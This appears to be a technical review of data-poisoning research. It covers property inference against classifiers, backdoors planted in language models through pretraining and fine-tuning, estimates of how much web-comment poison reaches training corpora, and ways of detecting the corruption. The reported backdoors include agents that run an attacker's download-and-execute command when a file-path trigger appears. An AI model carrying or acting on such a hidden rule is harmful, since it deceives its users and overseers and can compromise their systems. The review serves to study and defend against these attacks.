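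$$\frac{(1-p)(1-r) + p\,r/(\pi t)}{(1-p)\,r} = \frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{p}{\pi t(1-p)}$$

If the model's confidence matches the label frequencies, the clean logit *φ* of the minority label is log((1 − *r*)/*r*), and the poisoned logit is

$$\tilde{\phi} = \log\left(e^{\phi} + c\right), \qquad c = \frac{p}{\pi t(1-p)}$$

Chaudhari and colleagues give a different formula, log(*c* + *e*<sup>*φ*</sup>(1 + *c*)), with an extra term *c*·*e*<sup>*φ*</sup>. The term comes from a step in their proof that equates the probability of *x* with the probability of *x* together with the majority label, which is valid only if *x* always has that label. With *π* set to 1, their formula is exact for the poison that Chase and colleagues use, which copies examples with the property whatever their original label.

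The error matters little when the clean model is confident. Suppose *π* is 0.9 and the attacker adds 0.4% poison to distinguish a prevalence of 1% from one of 3.5%. For an input where the clean model gives the minority label a probability of 10%, the corrected formula predicts 36% at the lower prevalence and 19% at the higher one. The published formula predicts 38% and 20%. Both formulas clearly separate the two prevalences, but the label doesn't change at either one, so an attacker who saw only labels would learn nothing from this input.

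The corrected formula also explains why extra poison does less harm to this attack. As *c* grows, it outweighs *e*<sup>*φ*</sup>, which varies from input to input. The logits within each prevalence group then move closer together, while the distance between the two groups approaches log(*t*₁/*t*₀) instead of shrinking to zero. For 1% and 3.5%, that distance is about 1.25. By then the labels may be the same at both prevalences, but the confidence scores still differ.

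### How little poison SNAP needs

In the Adult census data, 0.4% poison was enough to distinguish a 1% share of women in sales jobs from a 3.5% share with 96% accuracy. (The paper's introduction attributes this result to the larger Census dataset, but its experimental section and list of properties place it in Adult.) With 0.6% poison, the attack exceeded 90% accuracy on all four medium-sized properties (prevalence 1% to 8%), while properties with prevalence above 10% needed up to 5% poison. This agrees with the flip threshold, which rises in proportion to prevalence.

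An attacker can infer a common property with less poison by targeting a smaller group within it. To tell whether white men made up 15% or 30% of a training set from the Adult data, Chaudhari and colleagues needed a 5% poisoning rate when they targeted all white men, but only 1% when they targeted those who had never married. This works if the share of white men who have never married is similar in both cases, because the size of the smaller group then indicates the proportion of white men.

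When the model returns only labels, SNAP needs the right amount of poison, as the earlier attack does. The poison must push the typical logit above zero at the lower prevalence while leaving it below zero at the higher one. For women in sales, the formula gave 1.23% poison, and the attack reached 98% accuracy with that amount. Larger amounts eventually made the attack worse.

Chaudhari and colleagues report that SNAP is more accurate than Chase and colleagues' attack and 56.5 times faster. At 3% poison, it distinguished 30% from 50% women in the Census data with 91% accuracy, compared with 57% for the older attack. But Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy with the same amount of poison when distinguishing 40% from 60%, which should be harder according to Theorem 9 because the window is narrower. The original code was not public, so the 57% comes from a reimplementation, which the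 original researchers helped with. SNAP is faster because it uses fewer shadow models, but how much more accurate it is remains uncertain.

### Testing whether a property occurs at all

If the lower prevalence is zero, the attacker is testing whether anyone in the training data has the property. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes this as a special case of property inference that researchers have demonstrated with and without poisoning. Poisoning is particularly effective here because a property that nobody in the clean data has acts like a planted trigger.

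SNAP needed at most eight poisoned examples to reach 95% accuracy on three such properties, compared with 29% to 62% without poisoning. In the hardest test, the attacker had to distinguish a dataset with no protective-service workers from one in which they made up 0.05%, which was about a dozen people or fewer because the developer had at most half of the Adult data.

Chaudhari and colleagues also estimated prevalences without starting from two candidate values. Their attacker first guesses 50%, trains shadow models with that prevalence and compares their logits with the real model's. The attacker then moves the guess up or down and repeats the process, halving the remaining range each time. With 1% poison, the estimate for construction workers was 3.1%, and the true value was 3.0%. Without poison, the estimate was 32.6%.

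The stated precision is 0.1 percentage points, but the search stopped after at most six steps, and halving the range six times narrows it only to about 1.6 points. The estimate for construction workers was also lucky, because the search tries 3.125% on its way down from 50%. For private-sector employees, whose true share was 40%, the estimate was 50.0% with 0%, 1% and 3% poison, which suggests that the search accepted its first guess. It reached 40.0% with 5% poison. The method gives a useful rough figure, but common properties require far more poison.

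How much such leaks matter is disputed. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant risk to privacy, because it reveals information about a dataset rather than about a particular person. It makes an exception for federated learning, where one participant's data may all come from one person, such as health measurements on a phone. The argument holds for the share of women in a census, but it does not address the companies in Chase and colleagues' examples, which want to keep sales figures or the mood of their staff from competitors. It is also weaker for existence tests, since learning that a small hospital's records include a patient with a certain rare disease may nearly identify that patient.

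### What the attacker has to know

Like Chase and colleagues' attack, SNAP assumes that the attacker has sample data and knows the training algorithm. It also assumes that the attacker knows the number of training examples. A partner in a joint project may well have all this information, but an outsider who plants emails or web pages is less likely to.

The game also assumes that the two possible datasets differ only in the prevalence of the property. A company whose email turns negative before a bad quarter is probably also writing about different things. Its negative emails would then differ from the attacker's samples, and the shadow models' answers would differ from the real model's.

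*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) measured how much attacks without poison depend on what the attacker knows about the developer's model. The attacks worked fairly well when attacker and developer used different types of model of similar capacity, and they could succeed with labels alone. They became much weaker when attacker and developer did not share a feature extractor, the part of a model that turns raw inputs into useful numbers. An attacker may therefore be hindered more by not knowing how the developer processes inputs than by not knowing the exact network.

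Recent work on classifiers has mostly kept the earlier assumptions. The black-box attack in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) still trains shadow models on datasets with different proportions of the property. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) looks for more efficient ways to build shadow models, but the attack still needs similar data.

Attacks on generative models have gone further, because these models produce samples that resemble their training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) attacked language models they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Their simplest attacker knows nothing about the model's design and has no similar data. The attacker prompts the model with a typical opening line from a patient, collects many responses, labels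 each response by whether it has the property being inferred, and calculates the share that do. The properties included the patient's sex and whether the conversation was about a mental disorder, which was true of 5.1% of conversations. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that generate networks of connected points. The attacker generates many networks and measures their average density.

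This simple attack was highly effective on models trained to write both the patient's and the doctor's sides of the conversation. It also worked well for properties that appear in both the patient's and the doctor's words. A second attack was particularly effective when the model had learned to write only the doctor's replies and the property appeared mainly in the patient's questions. This attack trains shadow models and compares how often certain words occur in their output, so the attacker again needs similar data and must know the dataset's size and the training procedure.

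None of these attacks on generative models uses poison, and their method does not work on a spam filter, which produces only labels or scores. An attacker who poisons a classifier still needs similar data, though not necessarily from the start. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse how attackers can work together, for instance when one poisons the training data and another queries the finished model. They also point out that an attacker can copy a model's behaviour by querying it and use the copy in later attacks. An attacker who has poisoned a spam filter could learn about it this way after its release, in time to interpret its answers, but would have to choose the property and the amount of poison before training begins.

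## Attacking the complement of a common feature

An attacker who wants to know how common a property is can poison either the inputs that have it or the inputs that lack it, because the share of one group determines the share of the other. If 95% of a company's emails have the property, 5% lack it, and corrupting the 5% takes far less poisoned data. In the method of Chase and colleagues, the attacker therefore replaces the property *f* with its complement, 1 − *f*, when *f* is common.

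The property in the email tone example can also be defined the other way round, so that *f*(*x*) = 1 if an email is neutral or positive. Suppose that 95% of 100,000 clean emails have this property, that 10% of the emails in each group are spam, and that nothing else in the text separates spam from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these emails lets everything through and is right 90% of the time.

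To make the filter treat neutral and positive emails as spam, the attacker has to pass the flip threshold *t*(1 − 2*q*). For negative emails the same calculation holds with 1 − *t* in place of *t*:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > (1-t)(1-2q)$$

| | Neutral and positive emails | Negative emails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean legitimate emails | 85,500 | 4,500 |
| Clean spam | 9,500 | 500 |
| Poisoned emails needed for a tie | 76,000 | 4,000 |
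| Poisoning rate | 43.2% | 3.8% |
| Clean accuracy after the flip | 14% | 86% |

One more poisoned email breaks the tie in either case.

The attacker submits fewer emails but may have to search through just as many. If the attacker uses only genuine emails, uses each one once, and finds them in mail with the same mix of tones, both attacks require searching through 80,000 emails (76,000/0.95 or 4,000/0.05). An attacker who writes negative emails or submits the same ones repeatedly avoids most of that work.

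### How Algorithm 1 chooses the poison

Chase and colleagues set out the choice in Algorithm 1. The attacker adds the two candidate prevalences, *t*₀ and *t*₁. If the sum is below 1, the attacker draws examples that have the property, and otherwise examples that lack it. The attacker then averages the drawn examples' original labels, each 0 or 1. If the average is above 0.5, the attacker relabels them all 0, and otherwise 1.

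The procedure can produce four kinds of poison:

| Poisoned examples | New label | When Algorithm 1 selects them |
|---|---|---|
| Have the property | 1 | *t*₀ + *t*₁ < 1, and label 1 is no more common than label 0 in this group |
| Have the property | 0 | *t*₀ + *t*₁ < 1, and label 1 is more common in this group |
| Lack the property | 1 | *t*₀ + *t*₁ ≥ 1, and label 1 is no more common than label 0 in this group |
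| Lack the property | 0 | *t*₀ + *t*₁ ≥ 1, and label 1 is more common in this group |

The paper also mentions four combinations, but it lists examples with label 1 that lack the property twice and omits examples with label 1 that have the property, the combination used in its theorem. This is evidently a misprint, since a remark after the theorem derives all four variants by replacing *f* with 1 − *f* and swapping the labels.

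The text and Algorithm 1 also differ in how the attacker chooses the label, and this difference would change the attack. In the text, the choice depends on the inputs that have the property, even when the attacker poisons those that lack it. If at least half of the inputs with the property have label 1, the attacker uses either inputs with the property labelled 0 or inputs without it labelled 1. In Algorithm 1, the choice depends on the labels of the group being poisoned. When that group is the inputs without the property, the two versions agree only if the two groups have opposite majority labels. Suppose that 90% of emails are spam whatever their tone. An attacker following the text would label negative emails "spam", which most of them already are. An attacker following Algorithm 1 would label them "legitimate", and only this version has much chance of changing the filter's answers.

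The less common label works better because it can flip more emails. Poison can change an ideal filter's answer only for texts whose clean copies mostly have the opposite label. In a group with 10% spam, less than 20% of the emails have texts that are more often spam than legitimate, so poison labelled "legitimate" can flip less than 20% of the group. Chaudhari and colleagues also observed that the less common label required the least poison. According to Chase and colleagues, an attacker who always used the same one of the four combinations would still succeed in most scenarios, but Algorithm 1's choice was the most effective in their experiments. They publish no figures for that comparison.

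### Why poisoning the absence reveals more

Chase and colleagues justify the choice of group by its rarity, but the choice also follows from Theorem 9. Leaving out the margin *τ*, which narrows every window by the same amount, the window of informative certainties has the width

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{1}{t_0} - \frac{1}{t_1}\right) = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t_1 - t_0}{t_0\,t_1}$$

If the attacker poisons the absence instead, the difference *t*₁ − *t*₀ stays the same and the product in the denominator becomes (1 − *t*₀)(1 − *t*₁). This product is smaller than *t*₀*t*₁ exactly when *t*₀ + *t*₁ is greater than 1. Algorithm 1 therefore always selects the group with the wider window, except when the sum is exactly 1 and the two windows are equally wide.

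Suppose the attacker can add 1% poison and wants to know whether 90% or 95% of the emails are neutral or positive. Poisoning those emails gives a window from 0.0106 to 0.0112, so the attacker would have to find texts whose clean copies are spam between 49.44% and 49.47% of the time. If the attacker instead poisons the negative emails, which make up either 10% or 5% of the total, the window runs from 0.101 to 0.202, and the informative texts are those whose clean copies are spam between 39.9% and 44.9% of the time.

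To find the share of emails that are not negative, the attacker only has to subtract the negative share from 100%. If the filter labels the informative emails "spam", few clean negative emails counteracted the poison, so 5% of emails are negative and 95% are not. If it labels them "legitimate", 10% are negative and 90% are not.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the prevalences approach one half. These are the window widths at 1% poison:

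| Candidate prevalences of the property | Window when poisoning its presence | Window when poisoning its absence |
|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| 60% or 70% | 0.0024 | 0.0084 |
| 80% or 90% | 0.0014 | 0.0505 |
| 90% or 95% | 0.0006 | 0.1010 |

More poison widens the window for presence. But a signed certainty cannot exceed 1, so the usable part of the window for 90% and 95% is never wider than 0.053, and reaching that width requires 47% poison.

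The widths in the last row differ by a factor of 171, but this overstates the gain because Theorem 9 depends on the share of all inputs that fall in the window, and the wider window applies only to the small group of negative emails. If certainties were spread evenly and had the same distribution in both groups, poisoning the negative emails would put 19 times as many inputs in the window when 10% are negative, and 9 times as many when 5% are.

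The theorem's strict limit on the learner's error still applies. When 5% of the emails are negative, the learner's error has to be within about 0.06 percentage points of the Bayes error, even if all the negative emails are informative. For the attack on neutral and positive emails, the limit is about 0.007 percentage points.

### What the experiments cover

Neither Chase and colleagues nor Chaudhari and colleagues published tests with candidate prevalences that add up to more than 1, so the case in which Algorithm 1 switches to the complement lacks a direct test.

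Two of Chase and colleagues' pairs of prevalences add up to exactly 1: 40% or 60% women in the census data, and 30% or 70% for the random value in the Enron emails. Taken literally, Algorithm 1 then selects the examples without the property, such as the records of men. But the two prevalences are the same for men as for women, so these attacks can show at most that poisoning examples without the property works, not that it works better than poisoning examples with it. The test on negative tone, with prevalences of 5% and 10%, was equivalent to one with 95% and 90% neutral or positive emails. Since the researchers started from the rare group, this test doesn't compare the two approaches either.

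A test by Chaudhari and colleagues on celebrity photographs comes closest. The dataset records whether each person is young, and the model predicts whether the person is smiling. The attacker wanted to know whether people not marked as young made up 25% or 60% of the training set, and poisoned photographs of those people. This is equivalent to asking whether 75% or 40% were young. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so Algorithm 1 would have selected the same photographs. Attack accuracy rose from 57% without poison to 99% with 5% poison. The researchers do not report trying the attack with poisoned photographs of young people instead, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

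### Where the symmetry ends

The two groups are interchangeable only for an attacker who wants to learn the prevalence. Someone who wants to block a company's neutral and positive emails gains nothing by poisoning the negative ones, because the mix of labels among the other emails doesn't change. An ideal filter would still deliver the neutral and positive emails, and the attacker would still need 43% poison to block them. A real filter may make some errors outside the poisoned group, but the attacker has little control over which emails they affect.

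An attacker who writes the inputs could also, at least in theory, use the absence of a common feature as a trigger. If nearly all emails contain a greeting, a spammer could submit spam without one, labelled "legitimate", and then leave the greeting out of later spam. The flip threshold suggests that this would take few poisoned emails, but none of the experiments described here tests it.

When prevalence is near one half, neither group is rare, so switching to the complement doesn't help. For example, with 1% poison, Chaudhari and colleagues' attack estimated the share of Black people in the census data at 10.3%, close to the true value of 10.2%, but estimated the share of women at 41.9%, when the true value was 52.1%. Targeting a smaller group within the common one, as they did with never-married white men, is more useful here. Across all the common properties they attacked this way, accuracy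 came close to 90% with 1.5% poison.

The complement of one value of a many-valued attribute can be a very mixed group. Suppose 90% of the people in a census dataset were born in the United States. The other 10% come from many countries and may have little in common besides being born elsewhere. This variety would not increase the total poison needed against an ideal learner, provided the label rates were the same throughout the group. Attacking a real model may take more, since *Fragile Giants* describes groups defined by meaningful attributes as harder to poison than clusters in a model's internal representation. A mixed complement may be harder still, although that is an inference from results on other groups. The attacker could instead poison people from just one of the other countries, provided their number rises and falls with the size of the whole complement.

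Some models also represent the presence of a feature more easily than its absence. SpamBayes scores only the words that an email contains, so a missing word adds no evidence. Training it on spam without the word "the" would slightly lower that word's spam score, making emails that contain it look less like spam, but would not teach the filter a separate rule about emails that lack it. A linear model with one weight per word and a bias term can learn such a rule, but only by raising the bias and lowering the weight of "the" by the same amount, so that the two changes cancel when the word is present.

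Neural networks can represent absence too. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves this by constructing a neuron from others that each detect the presence of a concept. The neuron is active when one concept is present but less active when a second is also present, so its activity partly encodes the absence of the second. The proof doesn't show how many poisoned examples a network would need to learn such a neuron. The 3.8% in the email example assumes a learner that handles presence and absence equally well, and a network that doesn't might need more.

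## Number or share of poisoned documents in language models

A language model generates text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, but an attacker can corrupt it in much the same way. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the passage before it. The property *f* is now an attribute of that passage, such as containing a certain string or discussing a certain person, and the model's behaviour takes the place of the label. When the passage contains the string, the model may write gibberish, switch to another language or obey a request it would otherwise refuse.

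Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to answer people, first from sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and often then from human preferences and from tasks with checkable answers. An outsider can most easily add text to the pretraining data, because anyone can publish on the web, but what the model learns from that text must last through post-training to affect the finished model.

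### Measuring success when the output is text

The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Researchers also run the same prompts without the trigger, since a model that writes gibberish all the time has no hidden rule, and its developer would notice the problem. Some also test strings that resemble the trigger to find out how precisely the model has learned it.

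A topic is harder to test than a string, because removing it changes the rest of the prompt. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes poison selected by keyword from poison selected by meaning, such as all texts about political issues. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to speak badly of one famous person whenever a prompt concerned that person, with no marker string. A second language model rated each answer's attitude to the person. The success rate was the share of negative ratings among answers that discussed the person, so a generally negative tone did not count.

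Early studies usually gave the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In 2023, Wan and colleagues instead reported a number, finding that 100 poisoned examples in instruction tuning made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found that several behaviours lasted through later training. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that 0.001% was enough for the simplest of these behaviours, producing gibberish on demand. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their results could not show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered.

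### 250 documents at four model sizes

Larger models need more training data, so an attacker who has to poison a fixed share of it must plant more text for each new generation of models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds per setting, they trained 72 models in total.

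Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have masked a weakening of the poison by the added clean text. The extra runs are evidence against this, since the two smaller models were about equally easy to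 poison when the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples. The main exception was that the attack required more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into single training steps.

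They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

### Poisoned pretraining data and finished agents

None of those pretraining runs continued through realistic post-training, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text. They then post-trained these models into agents that operate a computer by writing commands, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

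The attacker wanted the agent to issue a specific command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a sequence of punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

For each of about 1,000 prompts, Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the command, arguing that an attacker needs only one success among many attempts. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The punctuation trigger succeeded on 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively. The largest model's success rates for single answers were much lower, at 50.9% for the file-path trigger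 and 1.8% for the punctuation trigger.

The poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never issued the command without the trigger. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose gave the 92.7%, while those that imitated agent conversations gave only 3.2% with the same model and trigger.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison, with one training run per setting. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one success after all stages of training.

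| Poisoned documents | Model parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Punctuation | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Punctuation | 0% |
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | File path | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | File path | 0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Punctuation | 0.1% |
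| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Punctuation | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Punctuation | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Punctuation | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | Punctuation | 0.8% |

The 20.8% result looks like an outlier. Three runs of the same model with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus gave between 0.3% and 9.4%. The smaller corpus may have helped the attacker, or the random seed may have happened to favor the attack. Measured per answer, the success rate in the 20.8% run was 2.2%. In the three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, success rates varied although the number of these documents was constant, and did not rise with their share, which was highest in the smallest model.

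### Whether the results conflict

The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues differ from the low-count runs of Hu and colleagues in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Any gibberish | One exact command |
| Tokens in 250 documents | About 420,000 | About 50,000 |
| Training after pretraining | None | Three clean stages |
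| Runs per setting | 3 | 1 |
| Criterion | Average rise in perplexity above 50 | Command in at least 1 of 32 answers |

The target behaviour and the later training are more likely to explain the gap between the two studies than document length alone or the success criterion. Gibberish needs no particular content, whereas the agent has to reproduce an exact command inside a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues, yet success did not exceed 1.4%. The success criterion of one answer in 32 was also generous.

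When 250 poisoned documents have no effect on the finished agent, the model may have forgotten the rule or never learned it, and it is hard to tell which. A model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format, so it seldom issues the command even if it has learned the rule. In the largest model with the punctuation trigger and 0.1% poisoned data, the attack success rate was 0.4% after pretraining and 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

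Later training does not reliably remove a rule that the model has learned well. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate stayed between 91% and 93% from supervised fine-tuning to the end of training. However, Souly and colleagues saw the language-switching rule in Pythia fade gradually over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. The speed differed between three ways of mixing in the poison.

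The results are compatible. Souly and colleagues claim that the number of documents needed for a given behaviour hardly grows with the corpus. Hu and colleagues never found a small number that worked reliably at any size, so their runs do not test that claim. Their results show, however, that the figure of 250 documents does not hold for all backdoors in language models. Both studies used models much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

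Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden misuse of its tools, with success defined as a rate of at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The poisoned share did not predict the outcome, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether the required number stays constant than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning, where the amount varied a hundredfold.

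Even the number of poisoned documents doesn't fully predict how well an attack will work. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three fine-tuning attacks, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they chose.

### Testing the flip threshold as an explanation

The flip threshold offers a simple explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant. Poisoned documents have to outnumber the clean surplus, which is the number of clean documents that contradict the false rule minus the number that agree with it. If no clean document contains the trigger, this surplus is zero at any corpus size. For a natural topic, it grows with the corpus. Suppose one document in a million discusses some small company, always favourably. An attacker who wants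 the model to treat the company unfavourably then has to outnumber 100 documents in a corpus of 100 million, and 10,000 in a corpus of 10 billion.

A threshold of zero can explain why the number of poisoned documents needed did not grow as Souly and colleagues added clean data, since none of that data contained the trigger and so none of it could contradict the rule. But it cannot explain why 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a minimum number of training steps to pick up a pattern, and label counts do not include this minimum.

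Several experiments support the idea that a trigger needs more poison when it is common in clean documents. *BFClass* (2021) tested trigger words of different frequencies in text classifiers and found that the poison needed for 90% success rose almost linearly with the share of clean documents containing the word. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that poisoning 5% of a set of film reviews worked noticeably better with "vigorous" than with the much more common "strong". *BadNL* (2020) found only a slight advantage for rare words, but nearly all of its attacks succeeded, which left little room for a difference.

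An attack without a trigger gives more direct support. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model that had been instructed to love a certain target, such as Catholicism. The trained models then tended to name that target as their favourite. The outcome depended on the share of poisoned examples, as 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The poisoned prompts were of the same general kind as the clean ones, so every clean answer competed with the poison. The flip threshold predicts dependence on the share in such a case, although the result comes from one target and one trained model.

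The number of clean mentions of a trigger does not reliably predict whether it keeps its effect. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) planted triggers in a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it on clean text. Most triggers kept their effect even when they appeared often in the clean text, but words such as "great" and "bad" lost theirs when the task was to recognise sentiment. Clean examples seem to counteract a false rule only if training on them changes how the model responds to the word.

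Language models also respond to how consistent wrong answers are, not only to how common they are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on data in which each problem appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would have given the right answer a probability of 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while much smaller models did no better than chance. When the wrong answers followed a pattern that larger models could learn, the right answer's share fell from 55% to 43%. An attacker's false rule is consistent by design, so it may need somewhat fewer documents than a count of clean mentions suggests.

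The result that is hardest to reconcile with the explanation comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They tried to make models prefer one well-known name to another, such as Citroën to Renault. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's choice. According to the explanation, the share of poisoned documents should have determined the result, because the web contains plenty of text about both companies.

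The effect roughly followed the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the corpus. Just under 0.3 million poisoned tokens shifted the preference by 9.5 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11.1 points in a model eleven times larger, although they made up 0.01% of the smaller model's corpus and 0.001% of the larger model's. With 0.5 to 0.6 million poisoned tokens, the shift was 16.0 points in a model with 150 million parameters and 11.2 points in the largest model, so there was some dilution.

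This does not refute the explanation, because the larger corpora were used to train larger models, which may learn more from each poisoned text. The relevant property may also be much rarer than the topic. Many pages mention Citroën, but few compare it directly with Renault, and fewer still do so in the conversation format that Graf and colleagues used for both the poison and the test. When an attacker poisons a rare kind of sentence about a common topic, there are few clean examples to counteract the poison.

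Prevalence also varies a lot within one subject. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber and colleagues, counts medical terms in The Pile, a large public corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. The threshold predicts that false claims about an obscure medicine need far fewer documents than false claims about strokes. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when Alber and colleagues made 0.001% of the training data medical misinformation, harmful answers rose by 4.8% and results on standard tests did not change. This shows that small amounts of poison on natural topics can work, but a result at a single share cannot show how the amount needed scales.

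A proper test would keep the model and the behaviour fixed, enlarge the corpus, and vary only how many of the added documents contain the trigger in a context that contradicts the rule. None of these studies ran this test for pretraining. The explanation is well supported for classifiers and plausible for language models.

### Persistence of a planted preference

Clean supervised fine-tuning removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the agent experiments, however, larger models kept more of the planted rule to the end. Graf and colleagues measured a preference between two names, while the agent experiments measured an exact command tied to a trigger. Fine-tuning on general conversation may affect the preference more than the command, but no experiment has compared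 them in the same models.

### How much third-party text reaches the corpus

A text that an attacker publishes may never enter a training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that it does when posted as a comment on someone else's web page. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the pretraining data for open models. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers in the stored copies, not on the real sites, and ran the pages through an open data-processing pipeline.

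Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates, an inserted comment would reach the training data on about 0.13% of all pages (the paper's introduction says 0.15%). Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the low pass rate was not specific to the poison. Advertisements could not be used to insert poison because their content does not appear in the stored text.

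At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus. Only about 6,500 of the pages tried would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. To get in 50,000 poisoned pages, the number that gave partial success in one agent, the attacker would have to try nearly 40 million.

The calculation for 250 pages combines two kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish, whereas the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words of normal prose. Some developers also have a language model rewrite the training text. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, it removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The text most likely to reach the corpus is therefore the kind that faded most in fine-tuning. The estimate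 also comes from a single pipeline, and protection against automated posting on real sites would lower the estimate.

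## Finding the corruption by filtering and testing

Developers can look for poisoning in the finished model's mistakes or in the training data. Both searches are harder when the poisoned property is rare.

If a company tests its spam filter on 10,000 clean emails and measures 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The attack on the word "security", which appeared in 100 of 100,000 emails, lowers accuracy by 0.08 points, or eight extra mistakes in this test. The company would need about 560,000 test emails for a loss of that size to equal two standard errors. Comparing the old and new filters on the same emails removes much of the sampling error, but retraining usually changes other answers too, and the eight extra mistakes would be mixed in with those changes.

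About ten of the 10,000 test emails contain the word. A clean filter gets nine of them right and the poisoned filter gets one right. If the true error rate in this group were still 10%, nine or more mistakes out of ten would happen by chance about once in 110 million tests. Ten emails are therefore enough to detect the change if someone checks them separately from the rest.

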